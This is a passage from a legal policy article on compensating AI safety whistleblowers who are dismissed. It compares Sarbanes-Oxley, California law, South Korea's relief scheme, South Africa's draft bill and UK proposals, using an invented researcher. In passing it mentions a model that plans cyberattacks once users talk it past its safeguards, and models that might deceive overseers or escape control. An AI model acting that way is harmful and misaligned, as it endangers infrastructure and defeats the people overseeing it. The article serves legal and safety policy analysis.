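# Legal protection and compensation for AI safety whistleblowers who lose their jobs

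## What a dismissed whistleblower loses and who can be made to pay

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned of through work to someone inside the organisation, an authority or the public. The law ordinarily protects whistleblowers by prohibiting employers from punishing them for the report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, likewise defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation.

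Some employers punish whistleblowers even where the law forbids it, and the ban alone does not replace the income a whistleblower loses. Several laws therefore also require the employer or the state to cover lost income, legal costs, moving costs and medical care. Whether such requirements could protect researchers at AI companies who report safety dangers depends on details that are easiest to see in a single case.

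### An invented case

Ruth, an invented researcher, tests models for dangerous abilities at a frontier developer in San Francisco, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Her story starts from a hypothetical in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, which Bullock and Arnold (2025) wrote for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. A routine evaluation shows that a new model will plan and carry out cyberattacks once a user has talked it past its safeguards. These attacks could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get around, releases the model, and misstates the test results in public.

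Ruth reports the results in confidence to a government agency. Five weeks later the company dismisses her for mishandling confidential information. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, saying they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and say they had been raising safety concerns internally, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

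Ruth sues, but nearly every American state follows at-will employment, the rule that an employer may dismiss someone for any reason or none unless a contract or statute forbids the particular reason. Unfair treatment alone does not give her a claim. She needs a statute that forbids dismissal for what she did, and her report must meet that statute's conditions for a protected disclosure, which cover its content, its recipient and how she made it.

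The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, is a convenient model. Its whistleblower section covers employees of publicly traded companies who report certain federal fraud offences or a breach of securities rules. They must report lawfully, and to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, or someone at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. A post on social media would not be protected because the public is not on the list of recipients.

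Ruth does not have to be right to be protected, because statutes of this type require only a reasonable belief. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for people who draft such laws, explains this as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. She keeps her protection even if the agency's engineers later find that the model was less dangerous than her tests suggested.

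Ruth must connect her report to her dismissal. Retaliation means dismissing or otherwise harming a person because of a protected disclosure, so it also includes demotion, threats and harassment. Most disputes are about whether the disclosure caused the harm. The burden of proof determines which side must convince the court, and how firmly. Under the two-step standard that Ganz and Koch recommend, which also governs Sarbanes-Oxley claims, Ruth must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company is then liable unless it shows by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This standard is generous to employees, but Ruth's company can argue that it would have dismissed her for taking confidential test results outside the building.

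### The losses as they arrive

Ruth's salary stops at once. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the American bill of that name, cites self-reported median total pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at the AI company Anthropic, with 44 to 57% of it in equity (shares or similar rights in the company). If Ruth earns that much, she loses roughly $240,000 to $312,000 a year in cash and $245,000 to $317,000 in equity. Self-reported pay data are rough, and a median for engineers may not fit a safety researcher, but the split between cash and equity matters more here than the exact total. The standard remedy for lost salary is back pay, the earnings lost between the dismissal and the ruling. Some statutes double it, and courts usually subtract what the person earned elsewhere in the meantime.

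Equity vests over time, which means that the employee comes to own it in instalments. Ruth keeps what has vested, but she may be unable to sell it, because employees often depend on sales that the company itself organises (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). She normally forfeits any unvested equity when she leaves.

It is unclear whether a dismissed whistleblower can claim her forfeited equity as back pay. Gitau and colleagues report that American courts have accepted equity as a recoverable loss in some employment disputes but have also called such losses speculative, and that in *Shah v. Skillz* a California appeal court held that stock options are not wages. They suggest that a remedy without equity would cover only 20 to 30% of the real economic harm. By their own pay figures, however, it would cover 43 to 56% of a year's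 pay, so the lower estimate presumably includes a rise in the value of the shares, though they do not say so.

In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers, win or lose. Whistleblower statutes often require a losing employer to pay the employee's reasonable legal fees, without requiring a losing employee to pay the employer's. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employer also pays litigation costs and expert witness fees. Ruth gets this money only if she wins. Until then, she has to pay her lawyer as the case proceeds or find one who will work for free or for a share of any money she recovers.

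If she cannot afford San Francisco without a salary, she then has to move. A foreign researcher may have to move to another country. Many people at frontier developers hold visas such as the H-1B, which depend on the employer's continued sponsorship, so dismissal can end their right to stay and undo years of progress towards permanent residence. Money cannot restore either, and losing the visa also weakens the lawsuit. Ganz and Koch observe that a person who loses her visa may find it difficult to file a claim and pursue it in court.

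Outsiders tend to forget that a dismissed whistleblower may also lose health insurance. Many Americans get it through an employer and could be without it during a long dispute. Whether Ruth can recover her medical costs depends on the wording of the statute. The provision for federal employees in the U.S. Code lists medical costs, travel expenses and any other reasonable and foreseeable losses. Sarbanes-Oxley has no such list and instead covers "special damages", so her lawyer would have to argue that the term includes a therapist's bills or the cost of a removal van.

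Ruth's later job prospects may be her largest loss and are certainly the hardest to price. Few companies do the work she is trained for, their managers know one another, and a quiet decision not to interview her leaves no evidence. Sarbanes-Oxley provides for reinstatement, a return to the old job with the same seniority. Reinstatement may be worth less to a safety researcher than to an accountant in a large firm if the researcher has to go back to the managers she reported and rely on them for access to confidential systems. Courts can sometimes award future earnings instead, but they have to guess what career she would have had.

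These losses continue until the case ends. A Sarbanes-Oxley complaint goes first to the Secretary of Labor, and the employee can take it to a federal court only if 180 days pass without a final decision. Interim relief is a court order that protects the job or the pay while the case is undecided. Ganz and Koch would grant it whenever there is reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke the law, and they describe its current availability in the United States as inconsistent. A settlement could also shorten the wait, but Ruth would be negotiating without a salary against a company that can hold out.

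### Three ways of paying

Ruth's lawsuit relies on employer liability: the company pays her losses after a settlement or a ruling that it retaliated. She has to prove that she made a protected disclosure and that it was linked to her dismissal, but the relief can be broad. Sarbanes-Oxley entitles a successful employee to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole". Employer liability also puts the cost on the party that chose to dismiss her, which ought to discourage further dismissals, though how much depends on the amount. Gitau and colleagues compare a payout of $600,000 with the $6 billion a year that one company spends on stock compensation. The payout is 0.01% of that spending, too little to matter to the company's finances.

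Relief money comes from the state and goes towards losses the whistleblower has already suffered. In South Korea, for example, whistleblowers and their relatives may apply for the costs of treatment, relocation and legal proceedings (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Anti-Corruption 2026*). The applicant has to show the loss and its connection with the report. In principle, relief doesn't depend on a court first finding the employer guilty, so Ruth could receive it while her lawsuit is still going on. But taxpayers bear the cost, and a company that expects the state to look after the people it dismisses has no added reason to keep them.

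A reward pays whistleblowers for the value of their information, regardless of what they lost. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of financial markets, runs the best-known programme. It pays 10 to 30% of the money collected when original information leads to an enforcement action with more than $1 million in sanctions, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. The awards come from a fund financed entirely by violators' penalties. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to its *FY25 Annual Whistleblower Report*. The average was about $1.25 million each, though individual awards vary with the size of the penalty.

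Sums like these could far exceed Ruth's back pay, but they aren't based on her needs. Even an employee who kept her job can receive an award. Ruth, despite losing nearly everything, would receive one only if the agency acted on her report, won a penalty, and collected money from the company. That may take longer than her own lawsuit. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that the Act offers no monetary awards.

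### Dangers that break no law

Statutes may not cover AI safety reports like Ruth's, although we have assumed so far that one covers hers. Many statutes protect only reports of illegality, and it is not clear that her employer did anything illegal.

Sarbanes-Oxley helps Ruth only if it covers her employer and the misstated test results amount to fraud on shareholders. California's general whistleblower statute is much wider. According to LawAI, the institute for which Bullock and Arnold wrote, it protects reports of a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation. Ruth would still need to name a law that the company might have broken, although her reasonable belief would excuse her for being mistaken about whether the company broke it. Bullock and Arnold think that a prosecution might succeed after a disaster, since some American criminal laws are very broad, but that before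 one it is highly uncertain whether the company's conduct is illegal.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They wrote that ordinary protections were insufficient because "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". Bommasani and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the legal side, arguing that a company that releases a model in breach of its own published safety policy is clearly taking a risk but may not be breaking any law. Having the state pay instead of the employer doesn't close this gap. South Korea's scheme covers only acts punishable under 497 designated laws, according to ACRC's *Whistleblower Protection Practice in the Republic of Korea* (2025), a presentation by the commission that runs it.

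Some statutes protect reports of danger even when no law has been broken. British law covers dangers to health and safety as well as crimes and legal breaches, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. American federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, and the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would extend that standard to AI companies, but the bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

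California's SB 53, an AI safety law, protects reports of catastrophic risk, which it defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Ruth's model could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, which is too little to qualify unless she can argue that crippled infrastructure would also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

Going much lower could be risky, because companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold warn that a very broad law might let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor with impunity. They regard the "substantial and specific" wording as a sensible limit, and accept that it will probably leave fears of highly speculative future harm unprotected. That gap matters more in AI safety than in most fields, because so much of the work is predicting what a system might do.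 Ruth at least has a test result, but a colleague who argues that next year's model could learn to deceive its overseers has perhaps a few suggestive experiments to support the claim.

Ruth faces another difficulty because the company paid her to find dangers. Where a statute does not clearly protect reports made as part of ordinary duties, the employer can argue that she was just doing her job, not whistleblowing. Employers can most easily use this argument against people hired to look for dangers, who are also the most likely to discover a serious problem.

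Even if a statute protects her, Ruth has rent due this month and unvested shares that a court may or may not count as part of her loss. A duty to pay is useful to someone in her position only so far as the evidence indicates that the payment would be available for the report she made, large enough to cover what she lost, and early enough to support her until the case ends.

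## Laws and bills that pay a whistleblower's losses

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, Ruth has to wait for a ruling or a settlement before her employer pays, but other countries have tried or considered different arrangements. In South Korea, a public body can pay her without waiting for a judgment. South Africa's government published a draft bill in 2026 that would make the employer pay and would also provide state-funded lawyers and a share of any fine. In the United Kingdom, members of both Houses of Parliament have proposed an Office of the Whistleblower, which would pay her itself in one version of the bill and order the employer to pay in another. None of these laws and bills is specific to AI, so how much they help a safety researcher depends on how well her losses and her report fit their general wording.

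### South Korea's relief money

South Korea's Act on the Protection of Public Interest Whistleblowers dates from 2011. The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission (ACRC), a government body, receives reports under the Act, orders employers to undo retaliation and pays relief money. Article 27 lists the losses that relief money can cover. In the English translation held by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, UNODC's *Act on the Protection of Public Interest Whistleblowers* (2011), they are:

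- expenses for physical or psychological treatment
- moving expenses caused by a change of occupation or position, a transfer or a secondment
- the cost of litigation to restore the person's original situation
- wages lost while the retaliation was in effect
- other significant economic losses

Unlike the South African draft and the British bills, the Korean list names health care, relocation, legal costs and lost income together. Some of Ruth's losses fit it better than others. Her therapist's bills are clearly a treatment expense, but she would have to claim the price of replacing her health insurance as another economic loss. The list covers moving expenses for someone who takes a new job or whom an employer posts elsewhere, so the Commission might refuse them to a researcher who left an expensive city because she had no salary. American courts have struggled with whether shares count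 as wages, and her forfeited equity raises the same question, although she could also argue that it falls under "other significant economic losses".

An outside tester would do worse, because the Act excludes from that last heading any losses from a cancelled contract for goods or services. A firm that evaluates an AI company's models under contract therefore could not claim the lost business.

The whistleblower, her relatives, the people she lives with, and a colleague who gives evidence in the investigation that follows may all apply for relief money. Under Article 27, they must have had a loss or expense caused by the report, but they don't need a judgment against the employer.

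However, nobody has a right to the money. A board considers each application, and the Commission "may" then pay. The Act ordinarily gives the Commission 90 days to decide on a reward, but Article 27 sets no such deadline for relief money and leaves the procedure to a presidential decree. Relief money also mostly reimburses expenses already paid and wages already lost, so it could reach Ruth before her lawsuit ends but probably not before her rent is due. The Commission could pay nearly everyone or hardly anyone under this power, and only the record of actual payments can show how often it pays.

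#### Recovering the money from the employer

Once the Commission has paid, it takes over the applicant's claim against whoever caused the loss, up to the amount it paid. This is called subrogation, and it means taxpayers may not bear the final cost. If Ruth's employer owed her 100 million won and the Commission paid her 30 million, the Commission could pursue the employer for the 30 million it paid, and Ruth could pursue the employer for the other 70 million. The Commission also deducts anything she has already recovered elsewhere for the same loss.

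Subrogation partly answers the worry that a company will dismiss people more readily if the state supports them, but only if the Commission brings these claims and the employer can pay. An amendment in force since 7 August 2024 gives the Commission a legal basis for checking whether the employer can pay, according to Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2025*, a guide for lawyers. A large AI company would probably be able to.

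The Commission can also act against the employer directly. Under the 2011 text, Ruth has three months from her dismissal to ask for protective measures. If the Commission finds that the employer retaliated, it orders the employer to restore her position and pay withheld wages with interest, and sets a deadline of up to 30 days. The employer has 30 days to challenge the order in court. Ignoring a final order is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won (roughly $14,000). The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but the manager responsible might worry about prison.

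#### Connecting the loss to the report

The Act makes it unusually easy to connect a dismissal to a report. If an employer harms someone within two years of her report, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove otherwise. Ruth lost her job five weeks after her report, which is within that period.

The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission's article-by-article commentary on the Act, *「공익신고자 보호법」 조문별 해설서* (2023), explains that courts have set a high standard for that proof. It cites a Seoul High Court ruling that an employer must prove it would have had a clear reason to act even if none of the circumstances connected with the report had occurred. Showing only that it would have acted without the report itself is not enough.

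The reason Ruth's company gave was that she took confidential test results outside the building, which she did in order to report them. Under the High Court's approach, that reason looks too closely connected with her report to rebut the presumption. Article 14 also helps her, because it says that including work secrets in a covered report does not breach the duty of confidentiality, and it invalidates contract terms that prohibit such reports.

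#### The amendments of 2021 and 2024

The original wording on litigation suited an employee suing to get her job back, but was less clearly useful to one whose company sued her, for example for breach of contract. Since 2021, relief money has been available for all litigation costs arising from a whistleblower's report, according to Moon's *Expansion of Public Interest Report Compensation... Support for All Litigation Costs*.

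The 2024 amendment extended help to an earlier stage. Insiders could already get lawyers' fees when a lawyer filed an anonymous report for them. The amendment added fees for legal assistance more generally, according to Asia Economy's *Abolition of Whistleblower Reward Cap... Payment Within 30% of Recovered Amount*. Advice before reporting may help a safety researcher more than a refund afterwards, since a lawyer can tell her which documents she may take and which agency she may show them to.

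The same amendment abolished the 3 billion won ceiling on rewards, which can now reach 30% of the money that a public institution gains from the report. English-language guides to Korean law often misleadingly call these rewards "compensation". Under the 2011 rules, a report of a dangerous AI model that brought in no fine or other public revenue would earn no reward, however much the whistleblower lost.

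#### Whether the Act reaches AI

Relief money is available only for reports of a "violation of the public interest". This means conduct that harms public health and safety, the environment, consumers or fair competition, and that also carries a criminal penalty or certain administrative sanctions under a listed law. The 2011 list named eleven laws, including the Food Sanitation Act, the Blood Management Act and the Framework Act on Consumers, with others to be specified by decree.

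The list has grown to 497 laws. It had 180 at the start and 471 by 2023, according to the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission. Most of that growth came in one step in November 2020, when the number rose from 284 to 467, according to Asia Economy's *Strengthening Protection for Whistleblowers Reporting Admission Fraud and Forced Labor*.

It is unclear whether the list includes South Korea's AI Basic Act. The government promulgated the current version on 20 January 2026, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). Its latest amendments took effect on 22 January and 21 July, according to the timetable in a briefing by the law firm Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Even if the Act is listed, a researcher could rely on it only for conduct that it punishes or subjects to a qualifying administrative sanction, which may not include releasing a model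 with weak safeguards.

The Act might cover Ruth if she reported her company's false statements about its test results, provided those statements broke a listed consumer or competition law, though her concern is the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Act also protects reports of likely violations, so she would not have to wait for the harm. But a predicted danger counts only if it would breach a listed law. South Korea could remove this obstacle without changing its relief scheme by adding suitable AI offences to the list, as it has with hundreds of other laws.

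#### Proposals to simplify the scheme

In South Korea, a whistleblower who reports to the police or a regulator must apply separately to the Commission for protection. The National Assembly Research Service found that very few people apply, and linked this to poor information, a complicated procedure and fear of exposure. In February 2026 the legislator Bok Ki-wang introduced an amendment that would automatically connect reports to protection and payment, according to *복기왕 국회의원, 공익신고 뒤 ‘혼자 버티는 구조’ 바꾼다* (정, 2026). The government has also committed to amending five whistleblowing laws so that people receive the same support whichever law they report under, according to Open Government Partnership's *Amend Laws to Expand Whistleblower Protections and Support*. Both proposals would make the existing money easier to claim, but neither would protect reports of dangers that break no law.

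### South Africa's draft bill

South Africa passed its Protected Disclosures Act in 2000. The Zondo Commission, a judicial inquiry into state corruption, found that the Act lacked a clear procedure, offered no incentives and did too little to protect whistleblowers physically. The justice ministry drafted a replacement, and the Department of Justice and Constitutional Development's *Invitation for Public Comments Protected Disclosures Bill, 2026* (2026) invited comments on it until 14 May 2026. The published draft has blanks where the bill and gazette numbers belong. The consultation is the last stage that can be confirmed, so the bill cannot be assumed to be law.

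#### What the employer would pay

Section 28 would let a court make any order that is "just and equitable" if it was satisfied that someone had suffered for making a protected disclosure. The court could order the employer to pay compensation, to cover the person's actual damages, or to put right what it did. The section has no cap of its own and no list of losses. Ruth could claim medical bills and moving costs as actual damages, but she would have to persuade the court that the dismissal caused each of them. Under the South Korean list, an applicant does not have to argue that such expenses count in principle.

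The draft is more specific about the harms for which a court could compensate her, including being refused a reference, denied a job elsewhere or sued for breach of confidentiality. Ruth could complain about a bad reference or a lawsuit as well as her dismissal, though she would still need evidence of why another company declined to hire her. Section 20 would also free a whistleblower from civil and criminal liability for a disclosure made under the law if she reasonably believed she was revealing improper conduct. For someone who might otherwise face a trade secrets claim, this could save more money than a compensation order would provide.

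Ruth would have to show that she made a protected disclosure and suffered a harm "linked" to it. The employer would then have to prove that it did not retaliate. This rule is less generous than South Korea's presumption, under which the timing alone can be enough. How much it helped Ruth would depend on how much evidence of a link the courts required. She could ask for interim relief while the case was undecided, but the draft does not specify when a court should grant it or whether it must include pay.

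#### What the state would pay

Under section 23, a court would have to refer a whistleblower to Legal Aid South Africa, the public legal aid body, if she could not afford a lawyer and going without one would cause substantial injustice. Parliament would set aside money for this. Under a related amendment, a court that had considered the person's circumstances and any other help available could order Legal Aid to provide a lawyer "without delay".

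State-funded legal aid would give Ruth a lawyer from the start, whereas a refund would come only after she won. But legal aid is meant for people who cannot pay, so a highly paid researcher might not qualify until the dispute had used up her savings. It would also cover only her lawyer's fees and none of her other losses.

Section 22 would extend witness protection to whistleblowers and people close to them. It responds to the Zondo Commission's concern about physical safety. It may be the most important provision for someone who exposes organised corruption, but it would do little for a researcher who has lost her salary and faces no threat of violence.

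In February 2026 the President promised whistleblowers psychosocial, legal and financial support. The draft provides for legal support. Its only provision for psychosocial harm is that courts can award compensation for emotional and psychological trauma, and no public scheme pays for treatment as it becomes necessary. Financial support would come from the employer after a ruling or out of a fine after a conviction. The draft does not create the support fund that the civil-society group OUTA has called for, which could have covered the months before a judgment, when a dismissed employee most needs an income.

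#### The award after a conviction

If a court convicts an employer of improper conduct and imposes a monetary sanction, section 18 would allow it to award up to a quarter of that sum to the person whose evidence led to the conviction. If several people reported the same conduct, they would share the award.

This is a reward, and it would be paid only after an investigation, a prosecution and a conviction. The draft allows 12 months for the first investigation, with a possible six-month extension. Ruth could lose everything and still get no award if prosecutors declined to bring a case.

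#### Danger without a breach of law

The draft protects more safety reports than the South Korean Act. Its definition of improper conduct covers crimes, breaches of legal obligations and, separately, cases where someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". A report on a dangerous AI model could therefore qualify even if the company had broken no law. The definition applies wherever the conduct takes place, and "employee" includes contractors, consultants and trainees.

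The South African wording sets no minimum number of victims, unlike California's SB 53, but it does not cover purely economic harm. The tens of millions of dollars in damage from Ruth's model would therefore not be enough by themselves. She would have to explain how an attack on critical infrastructure could injure somebody. The wording does not make clear whether a judge would accept a laboratory test as evidence that such an injury was "likely", particularly if the attack depended on a user first getting past the model's safeguards.

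Under the draft, a whistleblower who reported a danger that broke no law could still get compensation under section 28 if their employer retaliated, because the retaliation would be unlawful. They could not easily get the larger award under section 18, because there would be no offence on which to convict the company.

### The British Office of the Whistleblower

British employees can already claim uncapped compensation from an employer that punishes them for a protected disclosure. Supporters of an Office of the Whistleblower object that the employee has to bring this claim herself, at her own expense, and may wait years for a hearing. Their bill has had several versions, which differ on who would pay the employee.

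#### The 2021 version

Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced the Office of the Whistleblower Bill in the UK Parliament in 2021. Under the bill, the Office could have maintained "a fund to support whistleblowers" and provided financial redress to people whose disclosures it judged had harmed their "employment, reputation or career".

This would have been a form of relief money. The bill's wording was in some ways broader than South Korea's, because harm to a career could include job offers that a whistleblower never receives. But the bill did not list particular expenses, set a deadline for payment, name a source of money for the fund or provide for recovering payments from employers.

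Lord Callanan, the government's spokesman, objected that the Office would be paying for something employers ought to pay for. He argued that uncapped tribunal awards were meant to deter bad employers, and that moving the responsibility to the Office "may break these vital links", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Callanan contributions to the Office of the Whistleblower Bill*. This is a fair criticism of the 2021 text, but it is weaker against state payment in general, because South Korea's Commission can pay first and pursue the employer afterwards. The Office could have kept the deterrent by doing the same.

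#### The 2022 version

Kramer's next bill, UK Parliament's *Protection for Whistleblowing Bill [HL]*, would have made the employer pay. The Office would have issued a redress order against an employer or other body that harmed a whistleblower. If the person had suffered loss or damage, the order had to include money, with no cap. The Office would have assumed that the whistleblowing caused the harm unless the employer proved on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) that it didn't. That is easier for the employer to meet than the American test of "clear and convincing evidence".

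Ruth would have had six months to complain to the Office and would not have needed to sue. The Office could have made an interim relief order while it investigated, if it considered this reasonably necessary to protect her interests. The bill did not specify what the order would contain, so it could have included continued pay but did not have to. Kramer predicted in the House of Lords that redress through the proposed Office would be far faster, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Friday 2nd December 2022* (2022). But the bill set no deadline for the Office's decisions, and employers could have appealed to a tribunal, which would have considered the whole matter afresh.

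The civil penalty for disobeying a redress order might also have been too small to deter the largest companies. It could have reached 10% of an employer's annual worldwide turnover, but never more than £18 million. Every company with a turnover above £180 million would therefore have faced the same maximum, including frontier developers with revenue in the tens of billions. The penalty would have gone to the Office, not to the whistleblower. Individuals who intentionally or recklessly retaliated would also have risked up to 18 months in prison, which could have mattered more to the managers deciding whether to retaliate.

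Like the South African draft, the 2022 bill covered danger to anyone's health or safety separately from crimes and regulatory breaches. It also covered circumstances that "may occur", a lower threshold than "likely". A researcher in London could therefore have reported that a future release might endanger people, without having to name a law that the release would break.

#### Who would fund it

The 2022 bill directed penalties to the Office and provided for Parliament to meet the government's expenses. WhistleblowersUK, the campaign group whose legal panel drafted the bill, now says in *The Office of the Whistleblower* (2026) that fines on organisations with poor whistleblowing standards would fund the Office and that any surplus would go to the Treasury. However, the group's own draft, the *Whistleblowing Bill*, sends penalties directly to the Office and contains no clause returning a surplus.

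The group compares its plan with the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, but that regulator says it is funded mainly by fees and passes its fines to the Treasury. If the proposed Office depended on fines, its income would be uncertain and it would appear to have an interest in imposing them. Under the 2022 design, this would not threaten Ruth's compensation, which her employer would pay, but the Office might lack the money to investigate her case quickly.

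WhistleblowersUK expects payments to follow the formula for personal injury claims, at no cost to the whistleblower. Personal injury damages in Britain can include treatment and both past and future lost earnings, so this would suit Ruth well. However, the formula is not in the bill, and the Office could adopt a different one. The group also says the bill contains no rewards, although its campaign page, *The Whistleblowing Bill*, calls for whistleblowers to be "recognised and rewarded by an independent body". The draft supports the claim that there are no rewards, because the Office would order redress for harm, and a whistleblower who suffered none would receive nothing.

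#### Where the proposal stands

The Labour MP Gareth Snell introduced the most recent version of the *Office of the Whistleblower Bill* (UK Parliament) in the House of Commons in December 2024. Its official description includes the power to order redress. In July 2025 the House of Lords considered an amendment that would have added the Office to a government bill on employment rights (Parallel Parliament, *Employment Rights Bill Debate*, 2025).

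Snell's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, according to Parallel Parliament's *Office of the Whistleblower Bill 2024-26*. The government has not adopted the idea. When an MP asked in February 2026 for a commitment to create the Office, the minister Darren Jones replied that he was happy to look at the details once her colleagues had written to him (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Mandelson*, 2026).

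### The designs compared

The table lists payments separately when they come under the same law but have different conditions. "None stated" means that the provision itself sets no cap, though other laws or later rules could still limit the amount.

| Design | Who pays | What it covers | Trigger | Time of payment | Cap | Does a danger that breaks no law count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: relief money (in force) | State, with a right to recover from the party responsible | Treatment, moving, litigation, lost wages, other significant economic losses | Loss because of a report; ACRC decides whether to pay | After the loss or expense; no judgment needed | None stated in 2011 text | No |
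| South Korea: protective order (in force) | Employer | Withheld pay with interest; return to former position | ACRC finds retaliation | Within 30 days of the order, unless the employer goes to court | None stated in 2011 text | No |
| South Africa: compensation (2026 draft) | Employer, its client or its agent | Actual damages and other fair compensation | Court finds retaliation | After the ruling; interim relief possible | None stated | Yes, if it endangers someone's health or safety |
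| South Africa: legal aid (2026 draft) | State | A lawyer | Court refers a person who cannot afford one | During the case | None stated | Yes, on the same condition |
| South Africa: award (2026 draft) | Comes out of the employer's fine | A reward, whatever the loss | Conviction and monetary sanction | After the conviction | One quarter of the sanction | Not without a conviction |
| UK: 2021 bill (not enacted) | Office of the Whistleblower | Harm to employment, reputation or career | Office finds that the disclosure caused harm | Not stated | None stated | Yes, if it endangers health or safety |
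| UK: 2022 bill (not enacted) | Employer or other responsible body | Any loss or damage | Office finds retaliation | After the order; interim relief possible | Expressly none | Yes, if it endangers health or safety |

South Korea has the most suitable way of paying Ruth, but its definition of what she may report is the least suitable. The South African draft and the 2022 British bill would cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law, but unless she obtained interim relief, she would get no compensation until somebody had ruled against her employer. The 2021 British bill would have covered such warnings and paid her from a state fund, but it described the fund in a single line and provided no money for it.

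## What American law offers employees of AI companies

Ruth works in San Francisco, so most of the law that could help her today is Californian. By default, no federal statute protects whistleblowers at private companies, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Congress has legislated one industry at a time, a practice Princeton CITP traces to a 1978 law for nuclear workers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add the AI industry. Until Congress passes that bill, an employee's protection depends largely on the state she works in.

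### California's general whistleblower statute

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a breach of a law or regulation.

The section applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job, so Ruth's company couldn't defend itself by arguing that reporting was part of hers. In 2023, in a case about a nightclub called Kolla's, the California Supreme Court held that a report counts even if the recipient already knew of the violation. That helps safety researchers, whose managers have often seen the same test results.

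Subdivision (g) is less helpful because it leaves employers free to act against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, and unpublished test results may well be trade secrets. Ruth's company dismissed her for mishandling confidential information, so it would probably rely on this exception.

An employee's best argument rests on a federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act. According to LawAI, the Act has since 2016 given people immunity from civil and criminal liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. This immunity doesn't protect them from dismissal, but a court might hesitate to let a company dismiss someone for a disclosure that Congress has protected from liability.

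Ruth would use the same two-step test as under Sarbanes-Oxley to connect her dismissal to her report. Under California's SB 497, as Gitau and colleagues describe it, a dismissal within 90 days of a protected report also counts as retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. Ruth lost her job after five weeks, which is within that period. South Korea's presumption lasts two years, so it also covers an employer who waits several months before dismissing someone.

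If she wins, Ruth can recover damages for what the dismissal cost her, and the court can order the company to pay her lawyer's fees. The company may also owe her a civil penalty of up to $10,000. Sections 1102.61 and 1102.62 let her ask a court for interim relief before the ruling. The court should grant appropriate relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and it must consider whether the dismissal would discourage other employees from speaking up. An order returning her to the payroll would help her cover rent and other immediate expenses, since damages might not arrive for years.

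All of this depends on a suspected breach of law. If a company releases a dangerous model without breaking any law, section 1102.5 doesn't protect the employee who tells the government.

### SB 53

California passed SB 53 partly to close that gap. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

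The whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53 cover only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An employee who tests models for dangerous abilities qualifies. An engineer who notices the same problem while fixing a server probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor.

#### Danger reports

A covered employee may report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve a single incident that could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

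Ruth's model falls far short of the damage threshold. It also attacks only after a user persuades it to bypass its safeguards, so the company could argue that the user directed the attack. Ruth would have to show that the model did the rest on its own.

SB 53 uses nearly the same words as the federal standard of "substantial and specific" danger but ties them to catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues consider its threshold much narrower than the federal one, which courts have not read as requiring a catastrophe.

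#### Reports that the company broke SB 53

The Act also protects reports that the company has violated the Act's safety rules, and here Ruth has a better chance. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and must not make materially false statements about its compliance. If Ruth's company promised in its framework to test its safeguards in a certain way and then misdescribed the results, she could report a breach of the law without showing that the model might kill anyone.

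In California, the largest developers now break the law if they breach their own safety policies, which closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues described. But a developer's framework only has to cover catastrophic risks, and the developer could write it narrowly enough to exclude Ruth's results.

Because SB 53 is a state law, the older section 1102.5 also protects an employee who reports a suspected breach of it, including the engineer fixing the server. SB 53 may help more people this way than through its own protections.

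#### What a successful employee receives

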